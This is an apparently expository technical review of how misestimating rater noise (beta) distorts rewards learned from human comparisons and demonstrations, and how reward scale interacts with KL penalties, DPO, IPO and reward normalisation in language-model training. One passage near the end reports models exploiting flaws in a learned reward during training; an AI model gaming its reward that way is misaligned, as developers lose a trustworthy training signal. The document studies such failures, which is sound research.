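Calibration gave no improvement for optimistic or pessimistic people. Their best-fitting β̂ varied more from one reward function to another, so an estimate from the calibration tasks was less useful for a new one. Sometimes all the candidate reward functions explained the behaviour about equally well, so no β̂ could identify the right one. For myopic people, calibration improved learning from comparisons when the bias was within a limited range, but the small improvement in learning from emergency stops wasn't statistically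 significant.

In a study with human participants, seven people each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions, using a table that showed the rewards for each colour. The researchers calibrated β̂ on four of the reward functions and tested it on the fifth, which gave 35 trials. Calibration significantly reduced regret when the learner used demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when it could choose between the two types of feedback (p = 0.0001), but not when it used comparisons (p = 0.34).

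The difference between the two types is understandable, since demonstrators had to steer at six steps per second and kept sliding if they didn't press a key in time. Participants making comparisons had unlimited time and could see on the screen how many steps each trajectory spent on each colour, so they made few mistakes. The human evidence for calibrating comparisons is therefore weak. The study also doesn't show that β carries over from rewards people are told to use to their own tastes, because participants judged only by rewards they were told to use.

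### Is it safer to guess low?

Ghosal and colleagues support their advice with three propositions. In the first, they state that if a person always chooses the best option, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for every finite β̂. A low β̂ would then be safe even with a perfect rater.

This proposition is false for the reward functions in the paper's experiments. Suppose a perfect rater answers one question and chooses the clip with an extra cup. With a β̂ of 1, the true weights of 0.8 and 0.6 give that answer a probability of 69%. Weights of 1 and 0, which also have length 1, give it a probability of 73%, so they fit better. The proof wrongly infers that because the chosen clip has the highest return under the true reward, no other reward function could give that clip a higher return. The proposition is also false if rewards can be any size, because doubling the true reward would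 always make a perfect rater's answers more probable.

By the second proposition, the learner becomes more confident as β̂ increases. The proof compares β̂ = 0, where a learner with a uniform prior learns nothing, with the limit as β̂ goes to infinity, where the learner rules out every reward function that disagrees with the person's choice. The example with ten answers shows the same pattern.

The third claim is that the probability of a rater's mistake under the true reward falls exponentially as β̂ rises. If a rater picks C although B's return is 1 higher, that answer has a probability of 27% under the true reward when β̂ is 1 and 0.7% when β̂ is 5. This is correct, but it matters only if other reward functions fit better. If rewards may take any size, one of these is the true reward function divided by five, which leads to the same decisions and gives the mistake a probability of 27%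 when β̂ is 5.

So the advice depends on the restriction as well as on the rater. The table below repeats the earlier example and adds a very careful rater, with β = 10, who values a cup at 0.96 and a plate at 0.28. Each cell gives the fitted rewards for a cup and a plate, with unlimited answers to the same two kinds of question:

| Rater | β̂ | Any size | Length at most 1 | Length exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
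| (0.8, 0.6), β = 1 | 5 | (0.16, 0.12) | (0.16, 0.12) | (0.99, 0.17) |
| (0.8, 0.6), β = 1 | 0.2 | (4, 3) | (0.79, 0.61) | (0.79, 0.61) |
| (0.96, 0.28), β = 10 | 20 | (0.48, 0.14) | (0.48, 0.14) | (0.99, 0.14) |
| (0.96, 0.28), β = 10 | 1 | (9.6, 2.8) | (0.75, 0.66) | (0.75, 0.66) |

If the modeller sets only an upper limit on the length, guessing high is harmless in these examples because the rewards just shrink. Guessing low causes the distortion, because the rewards would have to grow beyond the limit. If the length must be exactly 1, either mistake can cause distortion.

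Guessing too low a β for the careful rater can lead to a bad decision. This rater almost always chooses the extra cup and chooses the extra plate 94% of the time. With a β̂ of 1, the model can't predict a rate much above 73% for either, so it predicts nearly the same rate for both and infers that a plate is nearly as valuable as a cup. A robot would then deliver two plates rather than one cup, although the cup is worth 0.96 to the rater and the two plates together only 0.56.

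A low β̂ makes more sense when the modeller has few answers, some are probably mistakes, and a confident error would be harmful. This describes Ghosal and colleagues' experiments fairly well, since the learner had only five answers. But a low β̂ also slows learning. If 9 of 10 answers favour A, a modeller who sets β̂ to 0.1 is only 69% sure that A is better, compared with 99.97% when β̂ is 1.

### Combining several types of feedback

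When a learner combines comparisons with demonstrations, β̂ determines how much weight each gets. Suppose a person has a β of 2 for comparisons and 0.5 for demonstrations. The learner again considers two hypotheses, that one route's reward is 1 higher than another's or 1 lower. One comparison favours the first hypothesis, and three demonstrations, each a choice between the two routes, favour the second.

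With the right values of β, the comparison adds 2 to the log-odds of the first hypothesis and the three demonstrations subtract 0.5 each. The total is 0.5, which gives the first hypothesis a probability of 62%. A learner that sets β̂ to 1 for both adds 1 for the comparison and subtracts 1 for each demonstration. Its total is −2, which lowers the probability to 12% and makes the second hypothesis look more likely. Rescaling the rewards can't correct this error, just as it couldn't for the questions about cups and plates that differed in noise.

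The same error misdirects a learner that chooses its own questions. It usually picks the question it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, a comparison from this person provides on average 0.47 of the one bit needed for complete certainty, and a demonstration provides only 0.04. A learner that assumes a β̂ of 1 for both expects 0.16 bits from either, so it has no reason to prefer the comparison.

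Ghosal and colleagues tested the two effects separately by giving the learner the true values of β for choosing questions, for interpreting answers, for both, or for neither. In one set-up, β was 10 for comparisons, 1 for emergency stops and 0.1 for demonstrations, and the default β̂ was 1. The true values helped a lot with choosing questions, because the learner underestimated how informative comparisons were when it used the default. In another set-up, the default was 10 and the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for emergency stops. There, the true values helped more with interpreting answers, because even with the default the learner mostly asked for demonstrations, but it trusted them too much.

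They also found that the best type of feedback depends on β even when β is the same for all types. Comparisons were more informative for noisy people and demonstrations for careful ones. A person giving a demonstration can choose from many trajectories, and a noisy person will often pick one that gives little information about the reward. The learner can avoid this by offering just two trajectories, selected so that the choice between them is informative. This finding undermines the common rule of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons, which Jeon and colleagues found to work best in an experiment that treated all feedback as free of mistakes.

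Jeon and colleagues also studied how a person chooses which type of feedback to give. Suppose a robot is heading for lava, and the person can either correct its path or switch it off. Switching it off suggests that no available correction would have been good enough, but only if the person considered both options. Jeon and colleagues give this choice its own rationality coefficient.

In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, the true coefficient for choosing a type of feedback was 0, 2.5, 5 or 7.5, and the learner assumed values from 0 to 10. When the person picked the type at random, a learner that treated the choice as evidence about the reward formed badly wrong beliefs and had high regret. When the person chose with at least moderate care, the learner's beliefs were much less sensitive to the exact value of the coefficient. Jeon and colleagues suggest ignoring the choice of type when people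 seem bad at making it. They tested only this choice, so their results don't show what happens when β̂ is wrong for the answers themselves.

### Temperature compared with other errors in the model

Most theoretical work on wrong models of people concerns demonstrations. For demonstrations, the Boltzmann model usually makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the expected return from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. Rescaling the rewards rescales Q, so it can cancel a change in β, as it does for comparisons.

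Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which errors in the behavioural model still let a learner infer a reward that orders policies correctly. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with the wrong β still gets the whole ordering right, provided the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational (Theorem 3.2). The true β may even depend on the reward function, as it would if people took more care when the stakes were high, but it must be the same in every state. Any other error in the behavioural model can make the ordering wrong. If the learner only needs to find the optimal policies, it is enough that the demonstrator has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the best ones.

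A wrong discount rate γ, or a wrong model of how actions lead to new states, can change how the inferred reward ranks policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure this error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies the same way. A wrong β always gives an error of 0, but a wrong γ, however close to the real one, can give an error of about 0.5, which means the two reward functions are nearly unrelated.

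Potential shaping explains why. Suppose we change a reward function by adding 1,000 for entering a doorway and subtracting 2,000 at the next step for leaving it. If γ is 0.5, the second amount is discounted by half and the two cancel, so the change doesn't affect behaviour. If γ is 0.51, going through the doorway reduces the total reward by 20. A learner that assumes the wrong γ can therefore accept a pair of rewards that cancel under that γ but affect behaviour under the true one. Larger amounts would make even a tiny error in γ matter. Skalse and Abate note that excluding such reward functions might avoid the problem, although the modeller would have to be sure not to exclude the true one.

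*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a reason to expect the link between β and reward size in other models too. If a model's predictions change continuously with the rewards but don't depend on their overall size, it must predict the same behaviour for any two reward functions, because shrinking both towards zero makes them almost identical without changing the predictions. A useful continuous model must therefore respond to reward size, and its noise parameter can then compensate for a change in that size.

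These theorems are consistent with the distortion in the example with cups and plates, because they apply only when the learner's model can reproduce the observed behaviour exactly. In Skalse and Abate's extension to restricted sets of rewards, at least one permitted reward function must reproduce it. No weights of length 1 reproduce choice rates of 69.0% and 64.6% when β̂ is 5, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

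### Overconfidence and the choice of error measure

*Human irrationality* warns, based on simulations, that wrongly assuming people are rational can be worse than ignoring their behaviour. The simplest simulation used 20 random environments with three unknown rewards, each with four possible values. The simulated demonstrators had biases such as myopia, but the learner treated them as Boltzmann-rational with a β̂ of 10.

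A myopic person on a grid might go to a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A Boltzmann learner assumes that the person considered both, so it infers that the distant reward can't be much larger.

A high β̂ can produce the same kind of failure without any bias. These experiments measured log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth. In the earlier example with ten answers, ignoring the answers gives a log loss of 0.69, while using them gives 2.1 when β̂ is 1 and 10 when β̂ is 5. The experiments don't separate the effect of leaving out the bias from the effect of setting β̂ to 10. Ghosal and colleagues' results suggest that both mattered, because raising the default β̂ from 1 to 5 made learning from myopic demonstrations worse, and lowering it to 0.5 made it better. Still, a learner that assumed the right type of bias often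 beat the Boltzmann learner even when it assumed the wrong strength, so a better model of the person may help more than a better β̂.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic about imperfect models. They do construct a worst case, in which a demonstrator differs only slightly from the model but the learner gets the reward badly wrong. This demonstrator has to behave unusually at exactly the actions in the dataset, which they consider unlikely in practice. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, which requires the log-probability of each action to curve downwards as a function of the reward parameters, they prove that

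expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the true and assumed behaviour

where c measures how strongly it curves. Halving the divergence then halves the bound on the error. They apply this to mistakes about γ and about how actions lead to new states, but not to temperature. In their experiments with simulated people, and with a policy learned from ten real people's play in a spacecraft-landing game, the reward error fell as the assumed behaviour approached the true behaviour.

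Hong and colleagues measure error by the squared distance between reward parameters, so a wrong β adds error even when it only rescales the reward. If the true weights are 0.8 and 0.6 and the learner infers 0.4 and 0.3, the squared error is 0.25, whereas Skalse and Abate's measure gives 0. Skalse and Abate object that such distances can be large for reward functions that rank policies the same way and tiny for ones that rank them in opposite ways. Their objection is good if the only aim is to rank policies, but it is less convincing when the size of the reward matters, as it does when training weighs the reward against a fixed penalty.

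Some of Hong and colleagues' experiments also fix part of the reward in advance. In their grid world, one stopping point has a known reward of 1, and the learner estimates the reward for reaching a more distant goal. A wrong β̂ could make the learner overvalue or undervalue the goal relative to the stopping point, as it did with the plate when the cup's reward was fixed.

When rewards are very small, a slight error in the assumed behaviour can reverse the preference inferred with any continuous model. If β is 1, the rater chooses A 50.25% of the time when A's return is 0.01 higher than B's, and 49.75% of the time when it is 0.01 lower. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate suggest setting a minimum size for the rewards or normalising them. But this kind of restriction is also why a β̂ of 5 gave a false ratio of six plates to a cup instead of only changing the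 units, so a modeller who adopts it needs a better estimate of β.

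## How the fitted scale affects the trained policy

Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the behaviour of an agent trained only to maximise expected return. Scale matters when the training objective also includes a term that doesn't rescale with the reward. For language models, this term is usually a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, such as the model before this stage of training.

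### Weighing the reward against a penalty

The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence multiplied by a coefficient λ. If π is the probability that the trained policy gives a response and π_ref is the probability that the reference policy does, the KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the trained policy's responses. Training maximises

expected reward − λ × KL divergence

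Suppose a chatbot has only two possible responses to a prompt, and the better one's reward is higher by d. The reference policy gives the better response with probability q, and the trained policy gives it with probability p. Apart from a constant, training maximises

pd − λ[p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

At the best value of p, the slope of this expression is zero, which means that

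log(p/(1 − p)) = log(q/(1 − q)) + d/λ

So training adds d/λ to the log-odds of giving the better response. For any number of responses, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give the solution as a policy proportional to

π_ref × e^(R/λ)

Adding a constant to every reward multiplies all these terms by the same factor, so it doesn't change the policy. Scaling the rewards does change it, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ.

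In the table below, raters choose the better response 73% of the time, so the log-odds are 1, and the reference policy gives that response 20% of the time. The modeller divides the log-odds by the assumed rationality coefficient, β̂, to get the fitted difference d:

| β̂ | Fitted difference, d | λ | d/λ | Trained policy gives the better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 23% |
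| 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 97% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 65% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 65% |

The first three rows show that a wrong β̂ can change the policy a lot when λ stays the same. In the last three, β̂ and λ differ but their product is always 0.5, and so the policy is the same. In general,

d/λ = log-odds/(β̂λ)

so the assumed temperature, 1/β̂, and the KL coefficient affect the policy only through the ratio of λ to that temperature. When β̂λ = 1, training multiplies the reference policy's odds by the raters' own odds, which are 2.72 here.

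A developer who tries several values of λ and keeps the one that works best will therefore correct for a wrong β̂ without noticing. Copying λ from a project with a different reward model can leave the error uncorrected. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) warns that a weak penalty can turn a small gap in reward into a large shift in probability. With a λ of 0.01, a gap of 0.05 raises the probability of the better response from 20% to 97%.

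No single λ can correct for noise that differs between prompts. Suppose that on both a coding question and a medical one, the better response has a true reward 1 higher than the worse response, but raters have a β of 2 for code and 0.5 for medicine. If β̂ and λ are both 1, training raises the probability of the better response from 20% to 65% on the coding question but only to 29% on the medical one.

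ResponseRank (Kaufmann et al.) points out that the optimal policy in a deterministic task depends only on the order of the returns. Adding a KL penalty makes it depend on the gaps between them as well. If λ is 1 and the reference policy gives three responses equally often, rewards of 3, 1 and 0 produce a policy that gives those responses 84%, 11% and 4% of the time. Rewards of 3, 2.9 and 0 are in the same order but change the frequencies to 51%, 46% and 3%.

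### How DPO merges the two coefficients

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues, introduced it. The method reads the formula for the trained policy backwards, so that the policy implies a reward:

R = λ log(π/π_ref) + a constant for the prompt

Putting this into the Bradley–Terry model cancels the constant and gives

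P(1 over 2) = σ(βλh), where h = log(π₁/π₂) − log(π_ref,1/π_ref,2)

Here π₁ and π₂ are the trained policy's probabilities for the two responses, so h is how much training has shifted their log-odds. DPO adjusts the policy to minimise −log σ(βλh), where response 1 is the one the rater chose. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible policy, h in the two-response example is the log-odds of the rater choosing response 1, divided by βλ, the same as when a reward model is fitted first. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same optimal policy even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, provided a finite best-fitting reward exists.

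DPO therefore has one coefficient where the two-stage method seems to have two. Kruzhilov's *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that this coefficient equals λ divided by the scale of the raters' noise, or βλ in the notation used here, and that the likelihood cannot separate λ from β. A coefficient of 0.1 could mean a λ of 0.1 and a β of 1, or a λ of 0.2 and a β of 0.5. *SP^2DPO* (2026) sets the coefficient for each pair according to the reliability of its label. It describes this as varying the strength of regularisation, but the same loss could equally describe raters whose β varies from pair to pair.

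People often treat the DPO coefficient as a dial for how far the policy may move, with smaller values allowing more movement. Kruzhilov found that this can fail in practice, because the coefficient also controls the speed of training. The size of the gradient with respect to h is

βλ × σ(−βλh)

At the start, when h is 0, this is half the coefficient, so a tiny coefficient produces tiny updates. If training effectively stops once the gradient falls below some tolerance τ, the policy gets only as far as

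h = log(βλ/τ − 1)/(βλ)

and if the coefficient is below 2τ, it never moves at all. The distance peaks when the coefficient is about 4.6τ and then declines.

Kruzhilov tested this by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain gradient descent. The final KL divergence was 0.83 per token with a coefficient of 0.002 and 0.54 with a coefficient of 0.01, though the smallest coefficient tested left the model close to its starting point. Another experiment compared two runs, one with twice the coefficient and half the learning rate of the other. Their validation losses were almost identical, because the loss depends only on the coefficient times h, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about 3. Their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, differed by about 14 percentage points.

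The losses of two DPO runs with different coefficients aren't comparable. Even with the same coefficient, a lower loss doesn't guarantee a better policy. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a three-response example in which the policy with the lower DPO loss (0.59 against 0.64) has a slightly lower win rate and is further from the initial model.

The effect on training speed is less of a problem with AdamW, an optimiser that adapts its step size. Kruzhilov estimates that AdamW compensates well for coefficients in the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2. Dividing the loss by the coefficient removes the effect on speed without changing the optimum, so the coefficient still sets the target for h.

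### When no finite estimate exists

These calculations assume the raters' log-odds are known and finite. But if every label for a pair marks the same response as better, the likelihood keeps rising as the fitted difference d grows, so no finite d maximizes it. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, state the same result for unlimited data, where the best prediction is the log-odds and is therefore infinite when preference is unanimous.

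If every item has its own score, we can check whether finite estimates exist by drawing an arrow from one item to another whenever at least one rater has chosen the first over the second. According to *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022), Lester Ford proved in 1957 that a finite estimate exists, and is unique once a convention fixes the zero point, exactly when every item can be reached from every other by following the arrows. This is the graph version of Hamilton and colleagues' condition about splitting the items into two groups.

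Suppose raters choose A over B once and B over C once. A chain of wins leads from A to C but none leads back, so the gaps between the fitted scores grow without limit. If raters also choose C over A once, the estimates become finite and all three scores are equal. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that linking all the items through comparisons isn't enough to make the estimates finite, and that nobody can check whether they are finite until raters have answered.

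When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the question is whether some choice of weights can explain every answer. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* distinguishes three cases:

- Under complete separation, some scores put the chosen option strictly ahead in every comparison. The fitted differences can then all grow without limit.
- Under quasi-complete separation, some scores never put the chosen option behind but leave some comparisons tied. If raters disagree about A and B but always choose both over C, the gap between A and B is finite while their lead over C is infinite.
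- Under overlap, neither is possible, and the estimates are finite.

A simple reward function makes separation less likely. In the cup example, where w is the only parameter, a single mistake on any pair keeps w finite, but a large neural network can often fit every label. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats et al., 2024) notes that preference datasets often have only one or a few labels per pair, while the policy can have billions of parameters.

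Some developers also make the labels unanimous on purpose. Halpern and colleagues report that developers of many prominent systems replace the raters' answers with the majority vote and treat the disagreement as noise. If 73% of raters prefer one response and 27% the other, the training data then record only the majority's preference. This discards the mistakes and disagreements that set the scale in the Bradley–Terry model.

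### The case for IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that unanimous labels can make the KL penalty ineffective. If raters always prefer one response, the reward difference d is infinite under the Bradley–Terry model. Then d/λ is infinite for every finite penalty coefficient λ, so the optimal policy never gives the other response.

With few labels, DPO can push the policy towards always giving the same response even when raters disagree. If raters choose the better of two responses 80% of the time, there is a 51% chance that three labels will all favour it. DPO fitted to those three labels would push the policy towards giving that response 100% of the time. The true log-odds are 1.4, so with a λ of 1 and a reference policy that gives each response half the time, the trained policy should give the better one 80% of the time.

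Near-unanimous labels cause a milder version of the problem. Raising a preference from 50% to 91% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.9%. Training therefore rewards these two improvements equally, although the second changes the answer of only about one rater in a hundred.

Their remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO). It replaces the log-odds in the training objective with the preference probability itself, which can't exceed 1. For a dataset of pairs, the loss becomes

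(h − 1/(2λ))²

where h is again the shift in log-odds towards the chosen response. Unlike the DPO loss, this has a finite target even when every label agrees. If the reference policy gives two responses equally often and raters always prefer the first, the trained policies are:

| λ | DPO gives the preferred response | IPO gives the preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 51% |
| 1 | 100% | 62% |
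| 0.1 | 100% | 99% |

"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" reports an experiment that used DPO and IPO to train small policies on three responses, with one label for each pair. One response won both of its comparisons. After 18,000 steps, DPO gave that response almost all the probability at every regularization strength λ tested, while IPO stayed closer to the reference policy when λ was larger.

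Another of their experiments, with four options, is less convincing. The fourth option beats each of the others 75% of the time. With a λ of 0.1, IPO picks the fourth, but DPO picks the first, which loses to two of the others 75% of the time. They attribute DPO's choice to the first option's 99% win rate against the remaining one. But a theorem from Halpern and colleagues shows that, with unlimited data and options drawn independently for comparison, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by average win rate. If all four options are equally common, DPO's optimum should therefore also favour the fourth. The result probably reflects the sample or incomplete training rather than the DPO objective.

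When a share p of the labels favours a response, IPO's best shift is (2p − 1)/(2λ). With λ = 1, this is 0.45 for a 95% preference and 0.499 for a 99.9% preference, although the log-odds are 2.9 and 6.9. IPO thus avoids infinite differences partly by treating all large ones as nearly the same. It also doesn't separate raters' tastes from noise in their labels, since careless raters still produce a smaller shift than careful raters with the same tastes.

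*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO controls only the ratio between two responses' probabilities, not the probabilities themselves. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two responses 20% of the time and other responses the remaining 60%. With a λ of 0.5, the target for h is 1. A policy that gives the preferred response 2.7% of the time, the rejected one 1% and the others 96.3% meets this target almost exactly. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' proof that IPO has a unique solution avoids this case by assuming that the comparisons cover every response the reference policy can give.

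DPO has the same weakness. Fisch and colleagues prove that when every response appears in only one pair and has its own parameter, minimizing the DPO loss requires only that the probabilities of the rejected responses approach zero while the preferred ones keep some probability. The policy can therefore put almost all its probability on responses that nobody compared. They add that the DPO coefficient can limit how fast this collapse happens but can't change where the policy ends up.

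The problem can easily arise in mathematical reasoning, because one answer is right and the other is wrong. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) argues that DPO penalises wrong answers too heavily in this setting. Right and wrong solutions often share most of their text, so lowering the probability of a wrong solution can also lower the probability of the steps it shares with the right one.

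### What sets the scale of unanimous preferences

Real training runs don't produce infinite rewards. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary reward models cause less trouble than DPO because regularisation keeps them from fitting unanimous labels perfectly, and this underfitting keeps the final policy closer to the reference.

Label smoothing is one way to get a finite difference. Eric Mitchell proposed a version for DPO in 2023, in which the modeller treats each label as having a probability ε of being wrong. In terms of a reward difference d, the loss in Kruzhilov's summary is

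−(1 − ε) log σ(d) − ε log σ(−d)

When all the labels for a pair of trajectories agree, a loss that assumes a label error rate of ε is lowest at σ(d) = 1 − ε, where d is the scaled reward difference between the two. This gives d = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is about 2.2 when ε is 10%. For DPO, the corresponding shift in the log-odds between the two trajectories, relative to the reference policy, is h = 2.2/(βλ). Because this shift is finite, the KL coefficient β again affects the trained policy, with a larger β giving a smaller shift.

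Christiano and colleagues assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time. This caps the predicted probability at 95%, but increasing d always brings the prediction closer to the cap, so there is still no finite value of d that fits unanimous labels best.

A uniform prior on the probability that one response beats another also keeps the best-fitting reward difference finite, as Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) prove in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*. Their training loss weighs this prior against the label. When the model has seen one example comparison, a prior weight of 1 gives a fitted probability of 2/3 and a reward difference of 0.7, while a weight of 0.1 gives a probability of 11/12 and a difference of 2.4.

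Early stopping limits d because growth slows down as the model becomes more confident. If gradient descent acts directly on d, starting from zero, then

d + e^d = 1 + t

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. For long training runs, d is roughly log t, so training for ten times as long adds about 2.3. Weight decay, which penalises large parameters, has a similar effect. With a penalty of (a/2)d² on the average loss, d stops growing where σ(−d) = ad.

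All the results below are for the same data, one pair of responses with unanimous labels:

| What limits the fit | Stronger limit | Fitted difference | Weaker limit | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | ε = 10% | 2.2 | ε = 1% | 4.6 |
| Uniform prior | Weight 1 | 0.7 | Weight 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Early stopping | t = 10 | 2.2 | t = 100 | 4.6 |
| Weight decay | a = 0.1 | 1.6 | a = 0.01 | 3.4 |

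Suppose the reference policy gives the better response 20% of the time and λ is 0.5. With the smallest difference in the table, the trained policy gives this response 50% of the time, and with the largest, 99.96% of the time. The raters' answers provide no basis for choosing among these results. The developer's choice of ε, the prior, the penalty or the length of training determines which one occurs.

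These methods also tend to give every unanimous pair the same difference, whether the better response corrects a spelling mistake or removes a medical danger, unless the reward function links the pairs. Fisch and colleagues rely on such links by first training a reward model, then training the policy so that λh matches the model's reward differences. This carries the reward model's regularisation over to the policy. They also protect against errors in any one reward model by using a family of plausible ones. Their methods performed about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data. The trained policy takes on whatever scale the reward models have.

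### Normalising rewards before training

Many developers rescale rewards before training the policy. According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source code for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, does this before subtracting the KL penalty. It replaces each reward R with

(R − mean)/standard deviation

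Dividing rewards by their standard deviation removes the effect of β̂, because multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the standard deviation by ten. λ is then measured in standard deviations of reward. With a λ of 0.5, each additional standard deviation of reward multiplies a response's probability relative to the reference policy by e², about 7.4, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

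The standard deviation of the rewards depends on which responses the code samples. If the responses become more alike during training and the code keeps updating the standard deviation, the same gap in reward becomes larger after normalisation. In a batch of nearly identical responses, normalisation can then turn very small differences in reward into large ones.

Whether normalisation comes before or after subtracting the KL penalty also matters. *REINFORCE++* (2025) subtracts the penalty from the reward and then normalises the result over a large batch. This rescales the reward and the penalty together, so a reward ten times as large still counts ten times as much against the penalty.

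Another algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), normalises rewards among several responses to the same prompt. With two responses, the better one always gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether their rewards differ by 3 or by 0.03. Normalising over the whole batch would keep the difference of 3 a hundred times as large as the difference of 0.03. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models (2026)* warns that such choices about the zero point and temperature can affect exploration, stability and how well the policy handles unfamiliar inputs.

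Developers can also fix how far the policy moves instead of fixing λ. Lambert describes early systems that adjusted the penalty during training to reach a target KL divergence. In the example with two responses, a target of 0.47 leads to a policy that gives the better response 65% of the time, whatever the scale of the reward. If the rewards were ten times as large, the system would raise λ tenfold. Most modern systems keep λ constant, so the scale of the reward still affects their policies.

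Getting the coefficient right doesn't guarantee stable training. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise posts. They used a bonus for varied output, which doesn't involve a reference policy, instead of a KL penalty. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, every model started exploiting flaws in the learned reward, whatever the size of the bonus. Training with a KL penalty stayed stable at the same rate. At a lower rate, the smallest model did about as well with no bonus at all, so the learning rate and the reference policy mattered more here than the size of the bonus. They ran each configuration only once, so some of the differences between model sizes may be due to chance.

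### Adding learned rewards together

Scale matters even without a KL penalty when a developer adds several learned rewards together. The usual total is

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …

where the developer chooses the weights w₁, w₂ and so on. Doubling the scale of R₁ has exactly the same effect as doubling w₁, so the scale of each reward becomes part of its weight.

Suppose a developer trains one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, sets β̂ to 1 for both, and gives them equal weights. The raters have a β of 3 when they judge helpfulness but 0.5 when they judge safety, because the dangers are hard to spot. The helpfulness rewards are then three times their true size, and the safety rewards are half their true size. A response that is 1 better on helpfulness but 4 worse on safety gets a total that is 3 − 2 = 1 higher than the alternative, when it should be 3 lower. Changing λ can't correct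 this, because λ acts on the total.

The same thing can happen when one reward model trains for longer on unanimous labels, or when rewards come from different kinds of sources. *Decomposer (2026)*, which trains a model to turn music into programs, notes that the components with the highest variance can dominate the total even when the developer gives the others substantial weight.

*GDPO* (2026) tries to solve this by normalising each reward separately within the group of responses to a prompt, before adding them. It then normalises the total over the batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Suppose a prompt has two responses. The first passes a checklist, for a reward of 1, and has a preference score of 2. The second fails, for a reward of 0, but has a preference score of 5. The raw rewards add up to 3 and 5, so the second response scores higher. After separate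 normalisation, each response gets +1 on one measure and −1 on the other, so they tie.

*Arena-T2I Hard (2026)* used this method to train the image generator FLUX.1-dev. It combined a checklist of whether the image matched the request with a preference reward based on the Bradley–Terry model. Training on either reward alone made the other measure worse. Training on both raised the preference score by 3.5% and the checklist score by 10.5%, compared with 6.8% for the checklist score when training on the checklist alone. These results show that the two rewards work well together, but isolating the benefit of normalising them separately would require a comparison with a well-tuned weighted sum.

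Separate normalisation stops one reward from dominating by accident, but it doesn't measure how much people care about each. If the preference scores in the example were 2 and 2.01 instead of 2 and 5, the two responses would still tie, even though the second would fail the checklist and score only 0.01 higher on preference. To find the right weights, the developer could look for trade-offs between the two qualities that split raters 50–50, as with the cups and plates.
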